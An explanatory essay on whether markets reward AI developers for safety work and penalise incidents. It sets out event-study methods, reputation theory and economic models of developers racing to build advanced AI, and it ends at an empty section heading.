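# Do markets reward AI developers for investing in safety and penalise them for incidents?

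## How a safety record can affect a company's profits and share price

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI train and sell advanced general-purpose AI models. They spend some of their money and time on safety work, which includes testing models before release, restricting what the models will do for users, sometimes holding back a release, and funding research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as intended. This work is meant to prevent incidents, events in which a company's product or system causes harm or comes close enough for the press to report it.

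Laws require AI developers to do some safety work, and each company's managers decide how much more to do. If safety work earns back its cost by attracting customers or preventing expensive accidents, developers will do it voluntarily. If it doesn't, the most careful developers will have higher costs than their rivals, and governments that want more safety will have to require it or pay for it. Economists have long studied whether safety is profitable for carmakers, airlines and food companies.

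### Who can reward or punish a developer

A company's safety record affects its finances mainly through the people and firms that deal with it: customers, investors, lenders, staff and insurers. The other route is the courts, the only one open to people who have never dealt with the company.

Customers can leave a company with a poor safety record, or pay more to stay with a safe one. The video-call company Zoom risked losing customers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when its traffic surged and critics found its encryption weak. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how Zoom hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its systems and then introduced end-to-end encryption. The case is good evidence that Zoom's managers thought customers' confidence was worth paying for, but weaker evidence that the spending paid off, since nobody can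 observe the sales Zoom would have lost without it. Very large buyers can write safety requirements into their contracts without threatening to leave. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, sets safety, performance and reporting rules for its suppliers, and companies that want the contracts comply.

When investors expect an accident to reduce a company's profits, they pay less for its shares, and lenders charge it more interest. After BP's Deepwater Horizon well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Much of that fall reflected the clean-up costs, fines, lawsuits and lost business that investors expected, so adding it to those costs would count the same money twice. The additional cost is that a company that looks riskier pays investors and lenders more for any money it raises afterwards.

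Tomei and colleagues write an investor's valuation as an average outcome minus a charge for uncertainty:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

A project's risk-adjusted value is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected private return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it might vary), and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose a project has an expected return of $10 billion, and safety work cuts the standard deviation from $6 billion to $4 billion. For an investor with λ = 0.5, the project's value rises from $7 billion to $8 billion, so the safety work is worth $1 billion. With λ = 0.1, the value rises from $9.4 billion to $9.6 billion, so the work is worth only $0.2 billion. Tomei and colleagues think λ is low during AI booms, which would mean that investors reward caution least when money is most plentiful. E(X) does not include harm to outsiders unless somebody makes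 the company pay for it.

A safety record can affect profits through staff costs, because few people can build these models and several companies want to hire them. Suppose a researcher has offers from two developers and takes the one with the lower salary because she trusts its safety practices. That developer saves the difference in salary, and may save more if she stays longer. An incident raises staff costs when people resign and the company has to pay more to replace them.

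Insurers charge more for greater risk, which gives their clients a reason to reduce it. Owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas responded to higher premiums by making improvements such as new roofs, which they used to negotiate better rates. This works only if insurers can measure the risk and are willing to cover it, and for AI neither is certain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harms from their policies. A developer with such a policy would not get a lower premium for reducing those harms.

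Courts can make a company pay people it has harmed, even if they buy little or nothing from it. Fishermen and hotel owners on the Gulf coast could not hurt BP much by buying their petrol elsewhere, but they could sue. BP's clean-up costs and legal settlements came to $65 billion. Legal liability is harder to predict for AI, because courts have yet to settle what counts as reasonable care in releasing or using an advanced model. Developers may also take on a customer's legal risk by contract. Tomei and colleagues note that AI service providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up sales.

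### When safety work pays the developer

All these channels fit into one comparison. A developer gains from a piece of safety work when

R + (q × P) > C + D

The letters stand for amounts of money, apart from q, which is a probability:

- R is the extra revenue or cheaper finance that the work brings in.
- q is the fall in the probability of an incident. If testing cuts the chance from 3% to 1%, q is 0.02.
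- P is the private penalty, meaning everything an incident would cost the company itself: repairs, fines, damages, lost sales and dearer finance.
- C is the direct cost of the work, such as salaries, computing and outside testers.
- D is the delay cost, the profit the developer loses because the work makes it release a model later or in a restricted form.

q × P is the difference between the developer's expected losses without and with the safety work. If the work cuts the chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, the expected loss falls from 0.03 × P to 0.01 × P, a saving of 0.02 × P.

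Society's test has the same shape, but the whole harm H takes the place of P:

R + (q × H) > C + D

H includes both the company's own losses and the harm to third parties, people an incident can hurt even though they never did business with the company. When H is much larger than P, some safety work is worth doing for society but not for the developer.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. A developer is considering testing a new model for three more months. The testing would cost $50 million, and the delay would reduce profit by $200 million. The extra care would bring in $60 million from corporate customers who value it. The testing would also cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. Such an incident would cost the developer $4 billion, and society as a whole, including the developer, $30 billion.

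| $ million (invented) | Developer's test | Society's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra revenue or cheaper finance (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Expected loss avoided (q × P, or q × H) | 80 | 600 |
| Direct cost and delay cost (C + D) | 250 | 250 |
| Result | −110 | +410 |

The testing is worth $410 million to society but leaves the developer $110 million worse off. Even a careful, well-informed manager who answers to shareholders would skip it. The decision would reverse if the private penalty were above $9.5 billion, the extra revenue were above $170 million, or the delay cost were below $90 million.

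The society column probably understates the gap. When a developer releases late, some of its lost profit goes to a rival that was ready sooner, so society as a whole does not lose that money. The same is true of the part of R that comes from customers switching suppliers. If all of R and all of D were switching, the benefit to society would be $600 million of avoided harm and the cost would be $50 million of testing. Real cases lie between this and the column's figures, since users who wait for a better model do lose something.

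Preventing an accident saves the developer money (q × P) even if nobody notices the work that prevented it. Extra revenue (R) comes only from customers and investors who can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and mostly they cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this adverse selection, because responsible developers carry higher costs while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims. It proposes audits by outsiders with access to non-public information, so that buyers can see the difference and pay for it. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Until that changes, R depends a good deal on what developers say about themselves.

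P is also limited because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. A developer valued at $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm would bear at most a tenth of that harm. An incident can also harm competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of an incident that can set back a whole industry, including its safer companies. Competitors' losses count towards H, and the company that had the accident does not pay them.

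### How researchers measure the penalty

Outsiders have better data on P than on the other four terms, because investors put a new price on a listed company within minutes of bad news. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value by comparing the share's return with the return expected without the news. *Event Studies*, a chapter of an online textbook on data analysis, dates the first such study to 1933. Eugene Fama and colleagues made the method famous in 1969 by studying how quickly share prices adjust to stock splits. Researchers have since applied it to recalls, lawsuits, data breaches and many other events.

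The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher finds the date on which investors first learned the news, which may be earlier than the official announcement.
2. She estimates how the share normally moves with the market, using a stretch of earlier trading called the estimation window. Published studies have used 90, 100 or 250 trading days, often ending some days before the event so that leaked news does not contaminate the estimate. The usual equation is the market model, R_i = α + β × R_m + ε. R_i is the share's return on a given day and R_m the market's. Alpha (α) is the share's average drift, beta (β) is how strongly it responds to the market, and ε is the daily movement left unexplained.
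3. For the day of the event, she puts the market's actual return into the equation to get the expected return, and subtracts that from the share's actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. She adds up the abnormal returns over the event window, commonly one or two days and sometimes as many as ten. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. She tests whether the sum is larger than chance would produce, by dividing it by its standard deviation. A result beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant by the usual convention.

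Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion reports an incident. Its beta is 1.2 and its alpha is zero. The market falls 0.5% that day, so the company's expected return is 1.2 × −0.5% = −0.6%. Its shares fall 3%, so the abnormal return is −3% − (−0.6%) = −2.4%, or about $12 billion of market value. Attributing the whole 3% fall to the incident would overstate its effect by a quarter.

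On the second day the market rises 1% and the share rises 0.9%. The expected return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −0.3% even though the price went up. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.7%, or about $13.5 billion.

If the share's unexplained movement has a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, its standard deviation over two days is about 2.1% (1.5% times the square root of two). Dividing −2.7% by 2.1% gives roughly −1.3, which is short of the threshold for statistical significance. A loss of $13.5 billion is large, but this share can move that much in an ordinary week.

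This is why few event studies rely on a single event, and why a small number of events is a basic weakness of the method. If ten incidents averaged the same −2.7%, the uncertainty would shrink by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 0.7%, and the ratio of the two would be about −4, which chance would rarely produce. This assumes the events are independent, so events that cluster in time need statistical corrections.

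A second weakness is that other news on the same day can also move the share price. If a developer announces poor earnings on the morning a newspaper reports that its model leaked customers' data, the abnormal return reflects both, and researchers cannot separate the two. They usually drop such cases or shorten the window. A short window includes less unrelated news, but it also leaves out trades by investors who took a week to understand the incident.

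The third problem is that investors may already expect the news. Suppose they see a 40% chance of a lawsuit that would cost a company $10 billion. The share price already reflects $4 billion of that cost, so the company's market value falls by only $6 billion when the suit arrives. An event study measures only this later fall, so it understates the penalty for companies whose accidents investors expected.

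Even a cleanly measured abnormal return reflects only what investors believed that day. *Event Studies* cites 2026 research by Ben-David and colleagues, which found that the abnormal return when a takeover was announced had essentially no correlation with the value the deal later created. Investors may be better at pricing a recall than a merger, but the result is a reason to check share-price evidence against later sales and legal bills where those exist. Abnormal returns also measure only the effect on shareholders. A return close to zero after a serious incident means that investors expect the company to escape the cost, even if H is very large.

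### Which AI developers have a share price

An event study requires listed shares, and until 2026 several of the best-known AI developers had none. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, so their trading records are long enough for any estimation window. But they are so large that an event study could easily miss a penalty that would be serious for a smaller developer. The $4 billion penalty in the earlier example would lower the share price of a $4 trillion company by 0.1%, far less than it moves on a quiet day.

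xAI acquired a public price through a merger. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with it when it raised $75 billion from the public, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Trading began on 12 June 2026, the occasion of Ruwitch's *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (2026). By early December that made about 120 trading days, enough for a 90-day estimation window only if the incident happened in November or later. The shares also carry the rocket business, so they are a blurred measure of anything that happens to xAI.

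Anthropic joined Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that its shares closed that day 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows. Nobody can turn that 17% into a proper abnormal return, because estimating a share's beta requires a trading history. By 4 December Anthropic had eleven days of trading history, so event studies of it will have to wait until well into 2027.

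OpenAI has no listed shares. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public for the first time, known as an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, dated 1 December 2026, puts the listing in the first half of 2027.

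For now, outsiders learn OpenAI's value only when it raises money. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later cut the target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. With so few valuations, nobody can say how much any one incident contributed to such a change. The share prices of OpenAI's backers give a rough substitute measure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that talk of a delay pushed down shares in SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors. But SoftBank owns much else, so only major news about OpenAI is likely to have a visible effect on its share price.

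There is therefore little direct share-price evidence on AI developers, and much of what economists know about the size of R and P comes from older industries. People who study AI developers disagree about which terms of the condition matter most, and they hold three main views. The first is that reputation sustains safety work, because customers, investors and staff reward careful developers and punish careless ones enough to cover the cost. The second is that the race between developers outweighs reputation, because a company loses more by releasing late than it gains from a good reputation. The third is that the private penalty is heavy when an incident harms a company's own customers and light when it harms outsiders, so markets secure the safety that customers want and little more.

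## The case that markets pay for safety

The argument that reputation sustains safety work assumes that a good name earns money and that a company caught being careless loses that income. It doesn't require companies to be generous. Around 1980, economists worked out the conditions under which this holds for ordinary consumer goods.

### Reputation as a bond

Buyers cannot check some kinds of quality before they pay, such as whether a motor is quiet or a hamburger tastes good. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller of such goods honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers put no value on honesty. They assumed that every buyer would hear at once about any cheating and would never again pay that seller for quality they could not check.

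Even this boycott fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the good product. The seller then earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when they disappear, and it can profit once by selling a cheap version at the full price. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the cheap version. To get the good one, they have to pay a premium above what it costs to make. The premium works like a bond, because a seller that cheats forfeits the premiums on its future sales. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths similarly earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

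Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium also repays the seller for building its reputation. A newcomer has to sell a good product at the price of a bad one until buyers learn to trust it. The condition for honesty is simplest in the form that Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gave it in a working-paper version of the same article:

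p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Here p is the price, c is the cost of the good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the seller could pass off as good, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which the seller marks down money that arrives a year later. The condition is equivalent to (p − c)/r ≥ c − c₀. The left side is what all future premiums are worth today, and the right side is the one-off gain from cheating.

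Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of AI service costs a developer $100 per customer with careful testing and $60 without it. Skipping the tests gains $40. The customer pays $106, so the premium is $6 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the future premiums are worth $6 / 0.10 = $60 today, which is more than $40, so the developer keeps testing. At 20% they are worth only $30, so the developer stops testing.

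| Circumstances (invented) | Yearly premium needed | Is $6 enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% discount rate, no end in sight | $4.00 | Yes |
| The same, with sales growing 5% a year | $1.90 | Yes |
| 20% discount rate | $8.00 | No |
| 10% discount rate, but managers count only the next five years | $10.55 | No |
| 10% discount rate, but customers notice skipped tests only one year in four | $16.00 | No |

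The second row is the most encouraging for AI. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing company has more future sales to lose, so a smaller price premium is enough to deter it from cutting quality. The last row is the most worrying. Shapiro shows that when buyers may fail to notice true quality, the seller behaves as if its discount rate were higher. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a 10% rate has the same effect as a 40% rate. Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to notice even after purchase.

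A known end date is a bigger problem than a short horizon. If buyers know which year will be a seller's last, they expect it to cheat that year, since it has no later sales to protect. They therefore won't pay a premium that year, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Klein and Leffler conclude that no premium is then large enough to prevent cheating. A premium can still prevent it if buyers know only that companies do not last for ever.

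Their theory also explains why sellers spend money on things that look wasteful. High premiums attract new companies, which cannot win customers by cutting the price, because buyers think a seller with a low price has little to lose. The newcomers compete instead by spending on logos, signs and advertising, which would be worthless if their customers left. An AI developer's spending on safety research might reassure buyers in the same way, even if they cannot judge the research, as long as the money would be wasted if the developer lost their trust.

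Buyers should value this assurance most where poor quality would do the most harm. Klein and Leffler cite 1978 figures in which generic brands had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. The figures fit the theory, though they don't show that the branded tablets were safer. Hospitals choosing an AI model may also value this assurance highly, because poor quality could harm patients.

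Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality after a delay. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all settle on a level below what fully informed buyers would get.

### Which market forces apply to AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They count lost customers, lawsuits and the threat of burdensome regulation as reasons not to release an unsafe product. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore treat much of the harm it does as a cost to itself.

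Two of their points strengthen the case. They assume that developers care only about profit, but regard this as pessimistic because managers, investors and staff also dislike causing harm. They also doubt that being first is always valuable. A late entrant can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. If that holds for AI, the delay cost (D in the earlier condition) is small and safety work pays more easily.

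Askell and colleagues also describe where these forces fail. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one could wait to see which models fail, but that is dangerous if the first failure might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their models are either. The threat of losing premiums deters a company from knowingly skipping tests, but has little effect on one that honestly overestimates its model's safety. Some of the harm also falls on third parties, such as defendants misjudged by a biased risk-assessment tool that a court system bought.

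Their last worry is very fast progress. A developer that expected to get years ahead of its rivals might gain so much power over them that it no longer needed satisfied customers. In Klein and Leffler's terms, it would be entering its last period, and its reputation would no longer restrain it. Askell and colleagues also argue that competition can reduce safety spending even when ordinary market forces work, and the second view starts from that argument.

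### The race to the top

Klein and Leffler explain why a seller would protect its own reputation. Anthropic goes further and argues that one careful developer can also make its rivals more careful, which it calls a "race to the top".

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting a race to the top on safety among the company's values, and adds that "the market agrees" that reliable and secure systems are important. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the way the company competes can set off this race. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a summary of a WIRED interview with the company's president, quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" That is surely true, but it doesn't show how much more customers would pay, or how long they would wait, for a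 safer product. The summary also reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Anthropic's Claude models. This figure is weak evidence about safety, because customers may have chosen Claude for its price or its coding.

The company's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. It hoped that other developers would publish similar policies, which might then become industry standards or shape laws. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also said that the policy's principles had helped inform early regulation, and that California, New York and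 the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. It said the safeguards it switched on in May 2025 had come at a reasonable cost to the company.

Anthropic has an interest in this story, but the dates of its rivals' policies are easy to check and fit a race to the top. The dates cannot show that customers caused it, because OpenAI and Google may have been responding to governments, their own researchers, or the same worries that moved Anthropic.

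*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition fixes some faults. When a model behaves in untrustworthy ways, users complain, and its developer hurries to fix it before they leave. But Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. A race can make most developers somewhat safer and still leave one unsafe, so the essay argues that governments also need to set a minimum standard.

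The third version of the policy gave critics another reason for doubt. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, because a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI hopes that rivals will copy the new risk reports but worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

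### A model of who pays for safety

Many of an AI developer's customers build its model into their own products. A travel agency might use the model to run a booking chatbot, and if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency takes the blame. The developer therefore seems to have little reason to prevent such mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out when it would have a reason.

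The market contains one provider (the AI developer) and at least two competing firms that rent its model. They act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, counted in examples of training data.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and customers' demand sets the prices.

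The provider's profit is its fees minus the cost of running the model and of its safety training. A firm's profit is its sales minus the fee it pays the provider and the costs of production, its own safety training and accidents. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties.

Each unit a firm sells carries an avoidable accident cost of b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ. Here k is the number of training examples the firm adds, and n is the number the provider supplies. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, shrinks the provider's contribution because its general examples suit the firm's business less well. b is the avoidable accident cost with only the model's baseline training, and β measures how fast more training reduces that cost, though each extra example helps less than the last.

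A firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, so it aims for a total of

N* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of an example and A is the profit the firm loses for each unit rise in its production cost. It tops up the provider's training to this total. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

The provider pays for safety because a safer model saves the firms money, and the provider gets a share of that saving through higher fees. The same training serves every firm, so the provider's return grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, the provider does so much safety training that the firms do none themselves.

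Tsoy compares these choices with the ones that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and the firms. When the firms add their own training, they spend more than this amount. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so it gains much more than the industry as a whole. For five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give a total about 1.9 times the level that maximises industry profit.

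The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays for all of its training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it captures half of the gain in bargaining, and ρ is 0.5. While the firms are still adding training of their own, a provider that charges flat subscriptions collects a quarter of the number of examples that would maximise industry profit. If it charges by use in the same five-firm market, it collects about an eighth. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone.

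When every firm separately makes up the provider's shortfall in safety training, the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. Once the firms add nothing, the provider's training alone determines how safe the products are. The provider may then invest less or more in safety than is best for the industry, because competition also makes the firms willing to pay more for safety than it is worth to them collectively.

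The model supports the first view even where it looked weak, when the provider pays nothing for accidents. Such a provider still does safety work because its customers pay for accidents and will pay to avoid them. Moving some of the customers' existing liability to the provider would raise its fees and leave safety unchanged. Tsoy also finds that competing providers would do as much safety training as a single one and charge less, as long as customers find it costly to switch. This is in tension with the theory of reputation, in which sellers are careful because customers might leave.

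Other results are less favourable. More competitors can reduce the total amount of safety training, since each firm sells less and has less reason to invest. Safety is also generally lower if firms use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no provider earns fees by improving safety for everyone. Even if companies spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit, they may still spend too little for society, because industry profit leaves out harm to users and third parties that the companies don't have to pay for.

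Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It also has no release dates, so it leaves out the losses from delaying a product for safety work, which are central to the second view.

### What the evidence should show

If reputation sustains safety work, an incident that exposes a careless developer should cost its shareholders more than the repairs, fines and damages. This extra loss, the reputational penalty, should be large. In the earlier example, skipping the tests saved $40 per customer. To make skipping them unprofitable, the developer would have to lose future premiums worth more than $40 per customer if buyers always noticed, and more than $160 if they noticed one year in four. A smaller penalty could still show up in the share price while leaving carelessness profitable.

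If markets pay for safety, a developer should also lose business or have to cut its prices after a serious incident, while safer rivals gain customers. Buyers with the most to lose, such as hospitals and banks, should switch first. Developers with better safety records should be able to charge more for equally capable models. If customers instead renew their contracts after incidents and choose only on price and capability, a careful developer earns no premium for safety.

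## The case that the race between developers overrides reputation

Even if customers pay more for a safer model, a developer that spends three extra months on testing can end up worse off if a rival uses those months to take the market. In the earlier condition, R + (q × P) > C + D, the delay cost D may exceed the left side even when the left side is large.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why D might be large for AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its next model. A better model can speed up its developer's own research. Customers who have built one model into their work find it hard to switch. The cost of training leading models is rising so fast that the market may have room for only a few developers. However, they note that other economists expect the advantage from user data to be weak in some markets, and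 Askell and colleagues doubted that being first is always valuable, so the size of D is open to dispute.

A developer has less incentive to slow down if a catastrophe at any developer would ruin all of them. By slowing down alone, it would give up its lead and remove only the danger from its own models.

Heads of AI companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (recounted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Both men have an interest in blaming their speed on their rivals. Economists have built models to find out when that explanation would be true.

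### A race that only the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

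A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety.

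If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, neither knows its own capability, and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut too, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that level the chance of disaster is 50% and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half what it started with. Neither cuts further, because going to 0.4 would lower its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.24.

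The general rule comes from the same comparison. Suppose n teams all choose safety s, and one cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the gain is ε × se/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which gives

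s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. The number of teams matters because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. With five teams it wins a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting, while the extra speed is worth as much as before. In the example, going from two teams to five lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.2.

Knowledge of capabilities lowers safety too. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

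| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its level of safety is only its lead divided by the enmity, e, so it takes more risk when the second team is close. At low enmity, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

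All this depends on the assumption that the score is c − s, which makes safety purely a handicap. The model has no customers, so developers cannot gain anything from a reputation for safety.

### More developers, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model safety as a budget choice by firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI.

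Firms also race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows why this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe when someone reaches AGI is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. But a firm that stays out still expects to lose 90, with no chance of the prize. If it joins as one of five equal competitors, it expects 0.7 × 100 / 5 − 90 = −76. Joining is better for it unless its entry raises the chance of catastrophe above about 34%.

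More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains in a summary of the paper that with few competitors extra resources may make development safer, because firms can pursue both safety and speed. Limits on computing power could then increase risk. The economists also find that mergers, credible promises to go slowly, and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances. The promises matter most for the argument about reputation, because if one firm can convince the others that it will move more carefully, they should slow down too. This is a version of Anthropic's race to the top.

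These results hold only if being first brings a large reward and spending on safety leaves less money for speed. Research that made a model both more capable and safer would weaken the second condition.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Three developers go through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a developer that advances more slowly reaches each dangerous level better prepared. Each developer wants to maximise

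U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, where H is the danger accumulated across the industry. The second discounts for finishing T months from now, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the bracket, Π is a commercial prize, p is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is what the developer is worth without it. Finishing earlier raises p. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises it from 33% to 55%.

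A month's delay lowers a developer's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. It reduces only the danger from the developer's own models, which is a third of the total. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three developers would reduce accumulated danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If the three decided together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because a common delay does not change who wins. Gan attributes 0.25 points of the 8.3% to discounting, 0.5 to the shared hazard and 7.5 to the contest.

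| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |

On these figures, another month's delay at the common rule's pace removes little danger, while racing ahead gains a developer 2.75% of its value for each month saved. To keep the developer at that pace, customers and investors would have to reward its reputation for patience with roughly 2.7% of its value for each month it waits. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $27 billion a month.

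One developer slowing down alone also achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also helps little. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, because the six companies that joined it promised controls and audits but no limit on pace.

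These sizes depend on the model's assumptions and are not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and the model sets the strength of the contest to whatever makes that choice rational, so it was bound to produce a large contest. The share of risk attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest or the shared hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the average of the two orders falls from 65% to 44%.

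### Releasing before the tests are done

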